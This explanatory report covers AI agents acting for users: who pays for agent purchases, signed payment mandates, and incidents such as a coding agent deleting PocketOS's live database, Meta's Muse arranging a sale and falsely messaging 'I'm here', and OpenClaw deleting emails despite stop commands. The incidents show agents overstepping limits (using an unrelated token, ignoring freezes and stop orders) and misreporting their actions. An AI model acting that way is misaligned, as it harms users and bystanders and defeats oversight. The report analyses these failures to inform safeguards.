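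A principal can also create apparent authority through inattention. In a federal appeals case published by FindLaw, an employee ran up charges on her employer's American Express card without permission. The court held that the employer had given her apparent authority for later charges by paying the monthly bills without examining them. A user who pays her statements without reading them may likewise weaken her claim if she disputes an agent's purchases.

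A user in Fowler's position would probably do worse with a debit card. Debit cards and bank transfers come under Regulation E, which is more generous in one respect, because only *actual* authority counts. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or access code, unless she has told the bank to stop them. If that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is "fully liable", whatever she gave them access for.

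It is unclear how this applies to software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is a tool, the consumer made the transfer herself. If the relevant person is instead the company behind the agent, the consumer gave that company access to her account. She would probably pay in both cases.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct certain errors, including an "incorrect" transfer. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned in January that banks might end up paying for agents' mistakes. That seems unlikely in a case like Fowler's, where the amount paid matched the order exactly.

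If a shop fails to resolve a complaint about goods bought by credit card, the cardholder can also raise it against the card company and withhold payment. The purchase must generally exceed $50, and it must have been made in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home. Fowler's order was too small to qualify, and he had no complaint against Instacart, which delivered what the order listed.

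### What banks, card companies and regulators have done

By November 2026, Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, had found no rule or guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on AI agents. The Bureau seems unlikely to issue any soon, since the law firm Venable (2026) read the Bureau's agenda for the year as more concerned with reassessing existing rules than adding new ones.

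The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, discussed the problem with banks, technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates. Its white paper concluded that existing protections have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. In a press release, the association stressed that it was not calling for immediate new regulation. Banks have a reason to prefer delay, because a new rule might well make them pay.

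In the meantime, customers should expect to bear the loss. Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-verification company, told Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks hold customers responsible once they have authorised an AI to act. He recommends giving an agent read-only access, or a separate bank account with a small balance, which is a crude limit but one the agent can't get around.

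JPMorgan Chase is blocking AI agents that try to shop with card details a customer has given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Mastercard wants agents to use tokenised cards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). These replace the card number with a token that a card company can restrict to a particular agent or use. Mastercard's technology chief, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, that the company needs to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants a human to be able to refuse, but none of these measures settles who pays if the human doesn't refuse in time.

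American Express has gone furthest, promising in April 2026 to protect its customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. *The next generation of commerce*, which sets out the company's terms, limits this protection to agents that are registered with the company and send it a record of what the customer wanted, authenticated by the customer. The purchase must differ from that record, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. The company would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges directly resulting from the error.

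Claims may fail if the customer asked for something subjective, such as the "best" hotel. Fowler's request for the "cheapest" eggs is more objective, but checking it would require knowing what other shops charged at the time. The scheme also wouldn't have covered Operator's purchase, because Operator sent no record to anyone. In November, Kiplinger described American Express as the only card provider offering this protection, but the company's page describes it as a future benefit, with full terms still to come.

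### What a signed mandate proves

A spending limit would not have caught every mistake of this sort. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. Several companies are therefore trying to record what the user asked for as well as how much the agent may spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with *mandates*, digitally signed records of the user's permission.

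A digital signature is a code computed from the exact contents of a document and a secret key, which is usually stored on the user's phone or computer. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing a single digit in the document makes the check fail.

Google's original design, from September 2025, used three kinds of mandate. Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a dozen eggs for no more than $35, delivery included. The agent turns the request into a structured list of conditions, which she reads and signs as an *intent mandate*. The agent then shops, and the grocer sends back a basket showing the items, fees and total, signed to confirm the offer. If the user is present, she checks the basket and signs a *cart mandate*. If she is away, the agent can go ahead under the intent mandate. Finally, the card network and the bank receive a *payment mandate*, which records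 that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

If she later disputes the charge, an investigator can establish that her key approved those conditions and that nobody has altered them since. The investigator can also see what the grocer offered and whether the basket met the conditions. This is better evidence than Fowler had, but the result depends heavily on what the user signed, as these invented mandates show when applied to the $31.43 order.

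| What the user signed | Does the $31.43 order comply? | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Search for eggs, buy nothing | No | Very little |
| Buy a dozen eggs, total up to $15 | No | Very little |
| Buy a dozen eggs, total up to $35 | Yes | Whether the agent should have found a better price |
| Buy the cheapest dozen eggs, total up to $35 | On price, yes | Whether cheaper eggs were available |

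Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives a more expensive example. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer that drops the checked bags. Every payment is authorised and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, argues that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions under which the agent must check back, such as a ban on non-refundable bookings without the user's approval. That would help with the flights, but users would have to foresee the other possible errors too, and some may prefer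 to book the holiday themselves.

A mandate also does nothing if the retailer doesn't check it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using the standing access to her retailer account that she gave its software weeks earlier. Her instruction not to buy exists only in the AI company's records, so the retailer sees a valid login and takes the order, much as Instacart did with Fowler.

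Luitel proposes attaching a task reference number to every request, linked to a signed record of what the user allowed. The retailer would check that record before taking payment and refuse the order if the user had ruled out a purchase. AP2 supplies some of this evidence, but it doesn't decide who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records. Senator Warner's bill on consumer agents would not expressly require records that can be linked across companies. The federal standards agency, NIST, is working on how agents can prove their authority, but it proposes to start with agents inside organisations and address consumer agents that shop across many companies' websites later.

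### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026, after shelving an earlier attempt to let people buy things inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a digital wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card number. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build it. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the wallet opened first to Americans with the Pro subscription, and that by December 4 some subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could use it with American Express cards.

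The Wallet requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a step such as a fingerprint or face scan. This is a much stronger safeguard than Operator's prompt, which appeared only if the agent asked for approval. It should stop an agent from spending through the Wallet without its user's knowledge. It would not by itself stop an agent from using a card the user had already saved with a grocery service, which is how Operator bought Fowler's eggs.

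The terms do less for a user who approves a purchase and regrets it. Wagman reports that OpenAI leaves merchants to handle delivery and returns, and preserves the card's existing dispute protections. Those protections work best when someone stole the card or the seller failed to deliver. A user who approved the purchase with a fingerprint scan would struggle to call it unauthorised. OpenAI takes no commission for now, so it doesn't profit directly from a bad purchase.

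Merchants' fraud filters may also block these agents, and OpenAI is giving businesses guidance on how to let legitimate ones through (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

OpenAI expects users to hand over more of the decision in time. Wagman thinks they should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". But finding the right product often takes half an hour and approving it takes seconds, so a user who approves each purchase still keeps most of the benefit. The case for dropping the approval step is stronger for small, frequent purchases, or for concert tickets that could sell out before the user responds.

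### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in a long, angry post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

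The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing. Its login details did not match the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's systems accepted it for almost anything, including deletion. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept with it.

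A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A request through the API, the interface that lets programs send commands directly, took effect at once. Abdelwahab confirms this difference in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had used an older part of the API that lacked the delay.

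Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours.

The deletion also harmed rental firms that had not chosen to use an AI agent, and drivers who had probably never heard of PocketOS. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

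Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, but does not say whether the recovery relied on them. Tom's Hardware confirmed the recovery and reported that Crane and Railway were working together on better tools. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggested, though the deletion still harmed anyone trying to rent out cars that weekend.

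Railway changed the API so that deletions now wait 48 hours, as they do on the website. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to show more clearly how much access each token gives. It recommends that customers connect agents through a newer service that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user pick which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

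### What the user permitted and what the credentials allowed

In both Fowler's and Crane's cases, the agent's technical access was wider than its actual authority, and the systems it dealt with checked only the access. Fowler permitted a search, but his grocery login also allowed purchases. Crane permitted work on a test system, but the token in the file also allowed the agent to delete live data.

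A human employee with a master key can also open rooms they have no business entering, but they usually know which rooms those are and that they could be fired for going in. Abdelwahab points out that a person understands that "staging" and "production" mean different things even if the software treats them alike, while an agent may get the distinction wrong. An agent can also search thousands of files for a credential in the time it takes a person to open one.

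Computer security has addressed this problem since the 1970s with the principle of least privilege, under which each program should have only the access it needs for its task. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's customers could follow it. Crane writes that every token had full permissions and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest type. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

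Abdelwahab and Crane may both be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where software can act, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do, so that a token for managing domains could do nothing else. A token confined to the staging environment would probably have saved the database. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live system, it would have needed a token for the live environment, and that token might still have been able to delete the volume. Railway did offer finer permissions, but it designed them for outside apps that act for a user.

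Crane's team had tried to close the gap with written rules. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the instructions it had broken, including one never to guess. Another rule prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. As quoted, that rule covers only git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it didn't literally apply to storage. The larger weakness was that the rules were only text for the model to read, and Railway's systems didn't enforce them. An OpenClaw agent similarly deleted emails from its user's inbox after she had told it to check with her first.

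### Model, user or infrastructure

The simplest explanation for the PocketOS deletion is that the model behaved badly. When it met an obstacle, it guessed at a fix, looked for a credential that nobody had given it, and used it without checking what it would delete. Crane says he was already paying for what he considered the best model available, so he could not have bought a better one. He also lists earlier incidents in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions. In one, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. An unhappy customer gathered these complaints, which show that such failures recur but not how often.

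The agent's "confession" is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked why it did something wrong will produce a plausible explanation from the record of the conversation, but it may have no access to what led to the action. The list of broken rules accurately describes what happened, but it doesn't show that the model took those rules into account and then disregarded them.

Others would blame the user. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file where an agent could find it, and the newest backup the company could restore by itself was three months old. A careless employee or an intruder could have done the same damage. Crane says that Railway never warned him what the token could do, and that he would not have stored it if he had known. That is a reasonable defence of how he handled the token, but it is less persuasive about the backups, since he himself quotes Railway's documentation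 as saying that wiping a volume deletes them.

Crane puts most of the blame on Railway's infrastructure, and Railway's own changes support him. The company already considered a 48-hour delay sensible when a person clicked a button. It had not applied a delay to programs because automated systems rely on commands taking effect immediately and had generally done what their owners wrote them to do. An AI agent sends the same commands based on its own interpretation of a task, which may be wrong.

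All three explanations can be true. The database would have survived if the agent had asked first, if the token had carried narrower permissions or if the deletion had been delayed, and a recent independent backup would have made the loss minor. A more useful question is who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which is the test Wagman suggests for allocating losses. She compares it to the introduction of chip cards, when card networks shifted certain fraud losses to whichever side had not adopted the chip, and businesses upgraded.

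By that test, OpenAI should probably have paid for Fowler's eggs. It had already promised a confirmation step, and making that step reliable would have taken less effort than having every user watch every search. Railway seems to have been able to prevent the PocketOS deletion most easily, because it extended an existing delay to its API within days, and the change protects all its customers. PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup elsewhere at modest cost, so it might fairly bear part of the loss.

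Delays only work for actions that someone can hold back or reverse. Railway can keep deleted data for two days without inconveniencing many people. A grocer can't hold a same-day order for that long, and the recipient of an agent's email may read it before the user knows it exists.

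## Meta's Muse and the sale its user did not know about: losing track and losing control

An agent can make commitments in its user's name hours before the user learns of them. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price and a pickup with a buyer. Robb found out late that night, after the buyer had come to his building, waited outside and left.

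### The keyboard sale

Meta had launched Muse earlier that month. TechCentral's *Meta's new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) reported that Meta launched it despite internal objections, and that staff had seen the agent get around guardrails and expose users' photos. Robb told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that he tried Muse "like a guinea pig" to see whether it could spare him the haggling.

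Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes these timings from a message Muse later sent Robb. The buyer arrived at about 9:15pm and messaged several times. At 9:27, Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", which was false. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then used Robb's account to apologise to the buyer and propose rearranging the pickup. Robb learned of the deal only after Muse had apologised, and he thought the price was too low.

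David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied on X that the company was looking into the case. He added that when Meta had investigated similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that neither Robb's screenshots nor Singleton's remark about other cases established what Robb had permitted.

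The inquiry ended in October with an explanation that partly supports both of them. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and asked it to handle enquiries about the keyboard. When Muse asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always", assuming it would still check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

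So Muse stayed within its technical permissions, which were wider than Robb understood. It did not leak an address that he had kept from it, although the first reports seemed to suggest that it had. It is harder to say whether Muse had actual authority. A human helper who had the pickup address and was told to deal with enquiries could reasonably have believed that arranging a pickup was part of the job. But the helper would have asked Robb whether he would be in that evening, instead of telling the buyer that he was.

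Robb's losses were small. He got a bad rating, and a stranger was outside his building at night, though he says the building has security. The buyer wasted an evening. If Robb had been at home, he might have had to choose between selling at a price he disliked and turning away someone who had good reason to think he had accepted the offer, since the message came from Robb's account.

### When the agent's account of events is unreliable

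Muse's report to Robb came late, but it seems to have been broadly accurate. Other users could not tell whether what Muse told them was true.

Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., wrote in September that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Meta denied it. The software developer Manton Reece tested the claim by writing code that tried to open the Mac's message database. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) found that the operating system blocked the code unless the user had granted the program full access to the disk. An attempt to get in through another program that did have access brought up a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece concludes that Meta is probably right, but also that Muse made up its first explanation, which was that it had read Aten's notifications. Asking the agent, the obvious way to find out what happened, had therefore produced a false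 lead, and nobody has established what did happen.

In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse. Some had received messages about orders they never placed, a request for childcare that wasn't theirs, and career advice they hadn't sought. One employee used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing. Unprompted, Muse listed his Capital One balance as $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance as $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse, and he feared he was seeing another customer's accounts.

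A member of Meta's superintelligence team gave a different explanation, summarised in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026). He said that Muse has built-in prompts that cause it to message users between sessions to keep them engaged, and that the balances appeared to be hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up. He wrote that such hallucinations tended to involve uncomfortable topics such as money and security. Ma reports that the out-of-context messages were hallucinations. If so, nobody's bank details leaked, but anyone who relies on Muse to say what is in their account or what it has bought could be misled.

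Another employee's case looks more like actual access to private information. Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and she didn't recall letting it see other apps. A colleague said he had found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default. A Meta spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one. Both accounts could be true, or she may have agreed to something during setup and forgotten it. Users can lose track of the permissions they have granted as well as the agent's actions.

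MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) says Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation into whether Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. Investigators will need the company's system records to answer that, because the text of a message can't show whether a balance belongs to a stranger or was made up.

### The inbox deletion

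Robb didn't know what his agent was doing, whereas Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, knew what hers was doing but couldn't stop it.

Yue used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, she asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and told it to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails in bulk. She wrote on X that she told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she ran to her computer and stopped it there.

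Yue believes the agent lost her instruction to wait when its software summarized their conversation. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task produces more than that, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary. Programmers call this compaction, and her inbox was large enough to trigger it. Without the instruction, the model would have been working from a text that asked for a clean inbox and set no condition.

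As a sensible precaution, she had first run the same task on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had gone well. This gave her good evidence about how the agent sorted emails. But if her diagnosis is right, the test couldn't have revealed how the agent would fail with a thousand times more of them, because the small inbox never filled the model's memory.

Her stop commands failed for a related reason. A chat message is more text for the model, so it works only if the model reads it, interprets it and acts on it. Some agent software also holds new messages until the current step is finished. The operating system can end the program regardless of what the model does, but Yue could do that only from her desk.

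This is one person's account of one failure, and developers can fix both the summary and the stop command. But it shows that expertise is weak protection, since Yue's job is to study how to keep AI systems under control.

### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns across many such cases. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for cases that involved agents, then read the news reports behind 950 candidates. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed in its dealings with people. Two of the researchers sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also recorded whether the user was involved in each of the system's actions (low autonomy) or had handed over the task and was at most approving or watching (high autonomy).

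All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. The table lists counts for the five that arise while the agent is still working. The percentages, calculated from those counts, are the shares of the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents that involved each failure.

| Failure while the agent is working | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Users don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
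| Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |

Poor visibility and poor control make up a larger share of the high-autonomy incidents than of the others, while overstepping is equally common in both groups. Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers, because the databases contain what journalists and users reported. Failures that users don't see are the least likely to be reported, so the 38 cases of poor visibility are probably a severe undercount.

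The other seven kinds concern what happens once something has gone wrong, and what builds up over time. One especially useful distinction is between incidents in which the user had no time to step in, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and those in which the user stepped in but it didn't work, as with Yue's inbox. A faster alert would not have helped PocketOS, and Robb, who didn't know there was anything to stop, could not have used a better stop button.

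The paper's main claim is that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. Two of its cases make this plausible. A user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had gone. Google's programming agent Antigravity, asked to clear one project's temporary files, deleted an entire section of a drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and most of the data could not be recovered. The same mistakes by the same models would have done far less damage if Cowork had listed the files for the user to confirm and Antigravity had sent them to the recycle bin.

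But the claim is inferred from comparing different products in different situations. Nobody ran one model on one task under two setups and counted the failures. The definition of an agent is also broad. The 695 incidents include an Alexa speaker that played loud music at two in the morning and an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional headshot. The headshot edit and Operator's purchase of eggs both count as going beyond what the user delegated. Categories this wide make it less surprising that all of them appear at both levels of autonomy.

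The researchers checked their search by reading 280 of the records it had passed over, and found 23 more relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of categories looks fairly complete.

### The failures users are least likely to notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and looked for users' complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They left out cases where the agent wasn't able to do the task, such as fixing a bug, but included cases where it falsely reported having done it.

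The team read posts by hand to draw up a first list of failures, then used a language model to search for any that were missing. The final list has 23 categories, including exceeding authority, misreporting actions, and using up the user's money and time without making progress. A classifier built on the same language model then found at least one of these failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total.

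The researchers stress that this percentage is not a failure rate. People post when something unusual or infuriating has happened, and some of the largest of these communities are for programmers. When the team compared the classifier with human readers on 95 posts, about 95% of the failures it reported were real, but it found only about 66% of those the humans found. The 66% may be too high, because the classifier had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts.

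Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced agent users a concrete scenario for each type of failure to learn how common and serious the failures were. The scenarios helped because people asked to recall failures without them remembered only a few kinds. Participants judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible.

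These are participants' perceptions. Experience may teach people what to look for, or perhaps only people who noticed a failure know they experienced it, which would make failures look easier to spot among those who report them. Participants may also have rated some failures as severe because those failures would be hard to notice.

The same difficulty affects the estimates of how common each failure is. Agents running on without making progress was among the failures participants had seen most often, while exposure of sensitive information was the one the fewest had seen. Users can easily spot that an agent has spent three hours and $40 on nothing, but they may see no sign that it has told a stranger something private. Robb found out about his address because somebody used it. Exposure may really be rare, but a survey can't establish that when the people exposed may not know about it.

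### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

Users who look at an agent's work may still miss its mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it properly. They often did this deliberately, checking less when the stakes were low or time was short, which is reasonable. They also checked less after a run of successes. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

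Some people realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, usually because something had gone visibly wrong. One noticed when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Others described staying busy without thinking, approving commands or typing "this did not work, fix this" over and over. The amount of interaction is therefore a poor measure of supervision, and a company that counts clicks on an approval button could easily overestimate how closely people are supervising.

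The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people, who each completed several Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code was correct. In others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, so the participant saw an error. In the rest, it had a defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers recorded the outcome of each task, along with participants' confidence, clicks, typing, gaze and heart activity.

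People readily found defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed silent ones, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. For example, suppose an agent writes a program that calculates delivery charges correctly unless an order contains two parcels. A user who tests it only with a single-parcel order will see a correct price and miss the fault. Other people ran a check that did expose the problem but misread the result.

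The sample is small, and programming is unusual because code can be tested and most delegated work can't. That difference probably makes the result more worrying for people who delegate other kinds of work. The participants had the finished work in front of them, had tools for testing it and knew that someone was recording their eye movements. A Marketplace seller who glances at a notification on the bus has none of those advantages. He doesn't need a test to recognize that a pickup at 9:15 tonight is a bad idea if he will be out, but it is hard for him to see the plan in the first place.

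### Why more approval prompts can mean less scrutiny

Approval prompts seem the natural answer. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study it had released the month before, found that new users had the agent's actions all approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with several hundred sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

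A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, which may be a better use of their time. But people can step in only when something looks wrong to them, and the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment suggests that they would miss the silent defects.

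Users stop reading approval prompts because each one takes time and nearly all of them turn out to be fine, so they learn that reading them makes no difference. After a few hundred, they press "approve" as a routine part of starting the task. Meta knew of this problem when it designed Muse. Executives told Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve reflexively. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and lets tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead.

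Choosing the right actions to ask the user about matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and one of them is harmful. If it asks about all 100, the user properly reads one prompt in ten. If it asks about only ten, the user properly reads eight of the ten. Assume that the user always stops the harmful action if they read its prompt.

| When the agent asks | Chance that it asks about the harmful action | Chance that the user reads the prompt | Chance of stopping the harm |
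|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Before ten actions, well chosen | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Before ten actions, badly chosen | 10% | 80% | 8% |

Compared with an agent that asks about everything, one with well-chosen prompts lets the user stop the harm seven times as often while answering a tenth as many questions. If the prompts are badly chosen, she does slightly worse than she would with the agent that asks about everything, and she will probably feel safer. The figures in the last column are all optimistic, since people who read a prompt may still misjudge it.

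Robb's case belongs in the bottom row. Meta describes separate checks for sending email and making purchases, but after "Allow Always", Muse treated every Marketplace reply as routine, whatever its consequences. The same permission covers replies such as "Yes, it's still available" and "Come to this address tonight", although the second invites a stranger to the user's home. Axios reports that users can restrict Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, but none of those restrictions would allow the first reply and block the second if both are part of the same sale.

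His choice of "Allow Always" was reasonable, too. Someone who advertises a keyboard may get dozens of messages from people asking only whether it is still for sale, and approving each answer takes about as long as writing it. The prompt let him either do most of the work himself or give up control over all of it. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that users need controls between full delegation and full manual work.

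Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in a 2026 paper that agents push people out of the loop. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry about earlier automation in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, where she pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but takes away the practice they need to supervise it well. She was writing about trained operators of industrial plants, who were paid to watch the controls. A person who delegates her shopping to an agent does so to think about something else, so it would be odd to blame her for not watching the agent.

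### Logs, previews, limits and undo

No experiment has yet compared the main remedies on personal agents under everyday conditions, but we can at least consider whether each would have helped in the cases above.

Action logs are the easiest to provide. Techlicious reports that Meta promises a full audit trail of what Muse does, a notification before anything sensitive happens, and a second system, called Sentinel, that approves each of the agent's internet requests. Such records seem to have helped resolve Robb's dispute, since he learned the scope of his permission by reviewing the activity with Meta. But that took weeks, and it wouldn't have kept the buyer from making the trip. A log helps at the time of a sale only if the user opens it, and a user with time to read every entry probably has time to make the sale without an agent.

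Shorter logs might work better. Most of what an agent does, such as searching, comparing and drafting, matters little. The user mainly needs to know what the agent has promised, paid, disclosed or deleted. For Robb, that would have been a single line with a price, an address and a time. The software should compile this list from the agent's actions. If the model writes it from memory, the user may get something like the fishing enthusiast's bank balances.

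A preview shows the user the action before it happens. "Allow Muse to send Marketplace messages?" is a request for permission without a preview. A preview such as "Tell this buyer to come to your building at 9:15 tonight and pay $40?" (the price is invented) would almost certainly have stopped the sale, because Robb already knew he would be out. Muse could also have shown him the reply template, with his address in it, when he chose "Allow Always". Previews are much less useful when the user would have to investigate to find the mistake. Participants in the programming experiment could see the complete code before they accepted it, and many still accepted code with defects.

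An agent also needs a default for when the user doesn't reply. If it notifies her that a pickup will go ahead unless she objects, and her phone is in another room, the pickup could go ahead without her knowledge. If it asks for her approval and does nothing until she answers, she loses at most one sale. Waiting for approval is the better default for a visit from a stranger, but some users would prefer the agent to go ahead and book a restaurant table that may be gone in five minutes.

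Limits set in advance are attractive where prompts fail because they need no attention while the agent is acting. After the keyboard sale, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. But Yue had given OpenClaw much the same instruction before it emptied her inbox. An agent from the programming company Replit deleted a founder's database during an explicit freeze on all changes. In both cases, as at PocketOS, the limit was only text for the model to read. An email connection that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have protected Yue's inbox, and the agent could still have done its whole job, which was only to suggest deletions.

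Setting limits requires foresight, and few people who list a keyboard for sale would think to forbid an agent from claiming that they are at home. Meta is better placed to anticipate this because it sees thousands of sales. By default, it could require agents to get fresh approval before disclosing a home address or agreeing to a meeting. This would protect users who never open the settings, and would add perhaps one prompt per sale. Meta already accepts this reasoning for purchases, and a visit at night seems to need at least as much confirmation as a $15 order.

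Undo suits a different group of mistakes. The user can be inattentive for a while, as long as she notices the mistake before the time to reverse it runs out. Gmail keeps messages in its bin for 30 days, so an agent that can move emails there but can't empty the bin does limited damage. The owner of the family photographs would have needed the same protection for files. Undo would have suited Yue, because she noticed at once. It works best with a log short enough to read, which helps the user notice mistakes while they can still be reversed.

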